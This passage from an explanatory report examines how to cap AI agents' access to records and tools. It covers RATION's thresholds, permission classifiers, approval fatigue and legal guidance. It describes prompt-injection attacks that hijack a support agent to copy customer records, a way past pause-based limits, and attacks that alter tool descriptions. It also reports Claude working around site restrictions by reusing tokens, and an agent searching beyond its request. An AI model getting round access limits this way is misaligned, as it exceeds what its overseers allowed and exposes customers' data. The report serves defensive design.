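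Short chains also make it easier to establish who was responsible for a request. An investigator who finds that the duplicate checker read the wrong invoice has two earlier hand-overs to examine instead of seven. Muruaga points out that every hand-over adds another point where an attacker may gain control, so a short chain also has fewer places where an attack could have started. Go-betweens weaken this benefit, because their hand-overs don't appear in the chain. The company can partly compensate by logging the messages between agents.

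Instructions may also become less clear as agents pass them on. For example, the bakery's employee asks for a refund of one duplicate charge, the support agent summarises the request for the billing agent, and the billing agent summarises it again for the duplicate checker. If each hand-over kept every important detail 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of requests would survive two hand-overs intact and 77% would survive five. These figures are only illustrative, since an agent may correct an earlier mistake or make it worse.

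The tests of AGENTCAP and Muruaga's system don't measure whether agents make more mistakes at greater delegation depth. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on repeated payments, agents sometimes tried to repeat an action after a hand-over or restart, but the experiment doesn't show whether this becomes more common with each further hand-over.

The company could reduce misunderstandings by giving every agent the original ticket along with its instructions, but any instruction an attacker had planted in the ticket would then reach every agent.

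## How much usefulness do the limits cost, and how should they be set?

A limit can prevent leaks and still be a bad choice if the agent can no longer do its job. To judge a limit on the support agent, the software company needs to measure several things together:

- Tasks completed: the share of tickets the agent resolves correctly, both in normal use and during an attack.
- Harmful attempts that succeed: the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants.
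- Legitimate requests refused: the share of honest tickets in which a limit blocks something the agent needs.
- Delay: the extra time and computing that each ticket takes.
- Approvals: how often a member of staff has to make a decision.

Any single measure of a defence can mislead. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called Tool Filter, which picks the agent's tools before it starts work. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks such as shopping and managing code, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

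Wu's small test of FactGate showed that a refusal doesn't always mean a failed task. The limits reduced usefulness more on broader work, where FactGate rejected almost half of new reporting queries and agents completed fewer tasks under Muruaga's checks.

### Learning limits from past runs

Du and colleagues, from the AI company Perplexity, built RATION to limit how much an agent does over a whole task. It works in four steps:

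1. A language model sorts past requests into categories by their goal, such as support inquiries or changes to orders.
2. For each category, RATION lists the tools that agents used. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the number of tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, so about 95 in 100 of those runs stayed within it.
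3. When a new request arrives, a language model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated. "Refund invoice 5013, up to $1,900" gives a permitted invoice number and a maximum amount.
4. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it back and asks the agent to reread the request and reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so the agent can go ahead if it still considers the call necessary.

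The table shows results on four benchmarks, without RATION and then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

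RATION cost little usefulness here. The largest loss, five points on AgentDyn, is well within that benchmark's margin of error of about 12 points.

Of the four tests, DTap is the best guide to current agents. It covers 14 fields of work, uses an automated attacker, and ran the agent on GPT-5.4. The other three used the older GPT-4.1, partly because GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly every attack in AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence. In DTap's customer service tasks, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40.6% to 4.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 94.4% to 92.5%. In its tasks with customer records systems, the attack success rate fell from 54.5% to 16.7% and the task completion rate from 80.6% to 78.2%.

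### Which of RATION's limits did the work?

Du and colleagues also switched the limits on one at a time, using DTap's telecoms tasks and AgentDyn.

| Limits in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecoms | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits on single calls, from the user's request | 17.2% | 22.4% | 65.0% |
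| Also totals, from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Most of the protection came from limits based on what the user had asked for. Thresholds based on past runs helped on AgentDyn but stopped no further attacks on the telecoms tasks. Setting these thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile or the highest past value changed the rate of successful attacks by at most 0.4 percentage points.

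This is probably because many of the attacks need only one or two harmful calls, such as an email to the wrong person. When an agent copies a customer database, the harm grows with the amount it reads, so a threshold could matter more there. But RATION counts calls and tokens, and a single call can return one record or all 625 of the bakery's. Du and colleagues encourage companies to add measures of their own, but they didn't test the method on records. The ledger of distinct records for each ticket would supply the count.

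RATION also has a running cost. Agents used between 6% and 53% more tokens with it than without it, depending on the benchmark.

Attackers who know the system do better. Du and colleagues gave attack software up to 200 attempts at each telecoms task, with feedback after each one. Its two search methods succeeded on 12.0% and 15.7% of tasks, always by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the system restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

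### A cap for the support agent

Suppose the software company counts how many distinct records each of 1,000 past honest tickets needed. The figures are invented and cover three types of ticket. One type, the account review, is a larger job, such as checking a year of invoices.

| Records needed | Login problems | Billing questions | Account reviews | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 285 | 240 | 0 | 525 |
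| 4–6 | 12 | 180 | 0 | 192 |
| 7–12 | 3 | 150 | 0 | 153 |
| 13–20 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 21–40 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| 41–120 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 121–160 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 161–200 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 201–300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find the 95th percentile, the company sorts the tickets from fewest to most records needed and takes the 950th. If some tickets in each row need that row's highest number, the 95th percentile is 40 records and the 99th, taken from the 990th ticket, is 120.

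The company can use the same cap for every ticket or set a separate cap for each ticket type from that type's percentiles. The last column gives the most an attacker could take from one ticket, averaged over all 1,000 tickets, if isolation holds and the attacker can't choose the ticket type.

| Cap | Records allowed | Honest tickets interrupted | Attacker's average maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap, 95th percentile | 40 | 50 | 40 |
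| One cap, 99th percentile | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| One cap, the earlier limit | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| By type, 95th percentile | Login 3, billing 12, review 160 | 50 | 24.1 |
| By type, 99th percentile | Login 6, billing 20, review 200 | 10 | 33.8 |

The single cap of 40 records serves both honest customers and security poorly. It interrupts 50 tickets, all of them account reviews, which is half of all the reviews. An instruction planted in a login ticket could still expose 40 records, though login tickets rarely need more than 3. Raising the cap to 120 helps the reviews but triples the number of records an attacker could take from any ticket.

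Separate caps at the 99th percentile interrupt only 10 tickets, one fifth as many as the single cap of 40 does. The attacker's average maximum is still lower, at 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 33.8.

In practice, types may differ less than in this example. When Du and colleagues replaced their categories with one policy for a whole field of work, the attack success rate rose only from 6.4% to 7.5% on the telecoms tasks and from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn.

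### What can go wrong with the calibration

An attacker who can choose the type of ticket will choose an account review to get its limit of 200 records. The company should therefore decide the type from something the attacker doesn't control, or have a member of staff confirm each review before the higher cap applies. Staff would have to confirm 100 of every 1,000 tickets, which is a fair amount of work. Confirming only the reviews that go beyond 20 records wouldn't reduce it, because in this example they all do. It would take less work to let only each tenant's named administrators request a review.

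RATION gives requests that fit no category every tool and the highest thresholds of any category. This avoids interrupting unusual work, but it also lets an attacker get the same access by writing an odd request. For customer records, the lowest cap is a safer default for tickets that fit no type.

A cap based on a small sample can also be too low. If the company has n past tickets of one type, the chance that none of them exceeds the true 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 account reviews that chance is 37%, and in that case the cap would probably be too low. The company would need about 300 reviews to reduce the chance to 5%. Until then, it could set the cap at the highest past value plus a margin.

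Past runs show what agents read, which may be more than they needed. In Wu's test, the agent read more than twice as much without a budget, and its answers were no better. A limit set at a percentile of such runs would allow wasteful reading. The company can check a sample of tickets by hand to see which records contributed to the answer. It should also leave out any runs that it knows an attacker influenced.

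A new agent has no past runs from which to set limits. Du and colleagues tried setting RATION's limits from runs on requests invented by GPT-5.4. The rate of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but on Agent Security Bench, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. It seems better to let the support agent work for a few weeks with isolation and a generous cap, while the company records which tickets a tighter cap would have interrupted.

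### Predicting permissions from the task

A cap limits how much an agent reads with a tool, but many tickets don't need that tool. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a system that chooses permissions from the description of each task. The agent gets a permission only if its department may have it and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) predicts that the task needs it. Rules then remove risky combinations, such as both reading a database and sending requests to the web.

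The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a risk weight from 1 to 3, and the 15 weights added up to 31. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this total on average, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

That is a large difference, but the measure counts every permission the system removes, including those the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both layers, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. At that rate, 230 of every 1,000 support tickets would fail or need a person's help.

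The classifier can be stricter or more generous. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples. Unneeded risk is the total weight of the permissions that a task received but didn't need, averaged across tasks.

| Classifier | Setting | Unneeded risk | Tasks with every permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Strictest | 0.42 | 73% |
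| RoBERTa-large | Recommended | 0.53 | 79% |
| RoBERTa-large | Most generous | 0.97 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Strictest | 0.67 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Recommended | 0.91 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Most generous | 2.88 | 90% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct), averaged over the permission types, should be at least 90%. No setting met both. The small model's advantage is that a company can run it on its own computers and keep it unchanged, but it denied necessary permissions more often.

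Permission to read the database caused the most trouble, accounting for 25% of the unnecessary grants and 34% of the unneeded risk. The system can only grant or deny this permission as a whole, so Noyan suggests separate permissions for more and less sensitive data. Isolation and a record cap would also reduce the harm from a wrong grant.

The rules against combining certain permissions made no difference while the classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the total risk of three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, though the study didn't test this.

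None of the tasks was an attack, so the results don't show how the system performs against one. This matters for the support agent because a customer writes the ticket. If the classifier uses that text to decide which permissions to grant, an attacker can describe a task that seems to need more permissions. RATION has a similar weakness, since it treats the user's request as trustworthy. The system can use the ticket's text to remove tools, but should never use it to extend access beyond what the customer's login allows.

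### Making extra access cost something

An agent's needs may also change during a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent little access at first and letting it borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually, and the agent can see how much of the budget an action would use before choosing it. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all the access it has borrowed.

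The price per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term for each permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 with one of these present and 3 with two. The system refuses the third whatever the budget.

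In the paper's example, a coding agent has already read public comments, which are untrusted text. Read access to the project's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public project can also send data out. If the agent reads the code for 14 minutes, borrows write access only once it has a fix and returns it after six minutes, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for the full 20 minutes would use 240.

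In the second example, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect its user's 48 private code projects and publish them. The agent gets temporary access to one project a minute and reaches its limit after eight. The system then combines the agent's remaining requests into a single request for the owner's approval, covering 22 private projects. The owner doesn't approve it, and the rule about combinations blocks publication.

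These figures come from a simulation whose values Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate a concept. Nobody has shown that an agent would economise when it sees the prices. A study that Parkinson and colleagues cite gives some reason for doubt, because 6 of the 11 agents in it picked a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Charging by the minute also works poorly for customer records. The agent in the attack could read eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to copy them. A better version for the support agent would charge once for each new record, and charge more as the ticket's total rises above what is normal for that type of ticket.

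### What should happen at the limit?

Suppose an honest billing question needs 26 records and the cap is 20. The company has four main options.

| Response | Effect on the honest ticket | Most an attacker could take |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent can't finish and has to pass the ticket to staff | 20 |
| Return part of the data | The agent may give an incomplete answer as if it were complete | 20 |
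| Ask the agent to reconsider | The agent continues after a short delay | 625, after nine pauses |
| Ask a person | The customer waits for a decision | 20, or whatever the person approves |

The third row uses RATION's rule of raising the threshold by half after each pause. The threshold goes from 20 to 30, then 45, and passes 625 after the ninth pause. A hijacked agent that insists at every pause could therefore copy all the bakery's records, so pauses can't serve as the final limit. They still seem useful, because adding the thresholds reduced successful attacks on AgentDyn from 5.9% to 1.4%, even though a threshold alone never permanently refuses a call.

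Combining two responses works better for the support agent. It can pause at the 95th percentile of records for the ticket's type and stop for a person's decision at the 99th. For a billing question, it would pause at 12 records and stop at 20. In the example of 1,000 tickets, the agent would pause on 50 and refer 10 of those to a member of staff.

Returning part of the data is the worst choice for a cap on the whole task, because it causes the wrong totals and missing records described earlier. It can work for a single search if the tool clearly reports what it left out.

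### People who approve everything

Human approval helps only if people sometimes say no. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests how easily approval can become a habit, although most of the requests may have been fine. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider this approval fatigue a core weakness. It also reports Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately try to cause it.

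The support desk would have the same problem. If it handles 1,000 tickets a day and sends 10 to staff, they will see 3,650 requests a year, of which perhaps one is an attack. Someone who has correctly approved thousands of requests is likely to approve that one too. Caps at the 95th percentile would produce five times as many requests, and staff would probably review each one less carefully.

The request should show facts that the attacker can't influence, such as the ticket's type and its record total. Parkinson and colleagues warn against relying on the agent's own explanation, since a planted instruction may have shaped it. Combining related requests also helps, because one question about 22 private projects looks much stranger than 22 questions about one project each. The company can test its staff by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse.

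People can also supervise an agent by monitoring it and stepping in when needed, instead of approving each step. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A staff member could watch for tickets with unusual totals and stop the agent, though it may already have read the records by then.

### Agents that try another way

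An agent that is refused access may try to get around the restriction. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on websites during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The workarounds included reusing access tokens, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

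Ordinary errors can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5.4 12 tasks in which the web page it needed was missing. In 10 of them, the agent did something unsafe, usually by searching parts of the site that the user hadn't asked about. It also acted unsafely in 2 of 18 tasks in which a site rejected its requests for coming too fast. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the 30 tasks. The samples are small, but nobody was attacking the agent, so a company can't assume that only hijacked agents will try to exceed its limits.

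Every route the support agent has to the records must count toward the same total, including exports, saved files and requests to the billing agent. If the invoice search is blocked at 20 records but an export tool still works, a persistent agent may well find it. The refusal message should include an acceptable next step, such as answering with the records the agent already has or passing the ticket to staff. If the agent keeps trying other routes, the company can end the session and have someone look at the log.

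### What do the law and official guidance require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It also requires companies to apply this by default to how much data they collect, how they use it, how long they keep it and who can access it. It doesn't set a record limit for a support ticket or any other task.

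Official guidance on agents is no more specific. Bengio and colleagues find that guidance from Singapore, the United States and China agrees on least privilege, but describe it as "not yet an enforceable regulation". They recommend fitting permissions to the current task, checking access before each tool runs and limiting the rate of calls, but their least-privilege principle doesn't include a number either.

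Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, a human should approve high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. A ticket that passes the 99th percentile for its type could reasonably count as unusual behaviour. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably don't include an ordinary support agent.

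The company therefore has to choose its own limits and be able to explain them. Records of past tickets help, but a percentile only shows how many records are usually read per ticket, and the data protection rule requires limiting access to what is necessary. For example, if a login problem needs two records and the agent reads six, it has read four too many even though it stayed within its cap.
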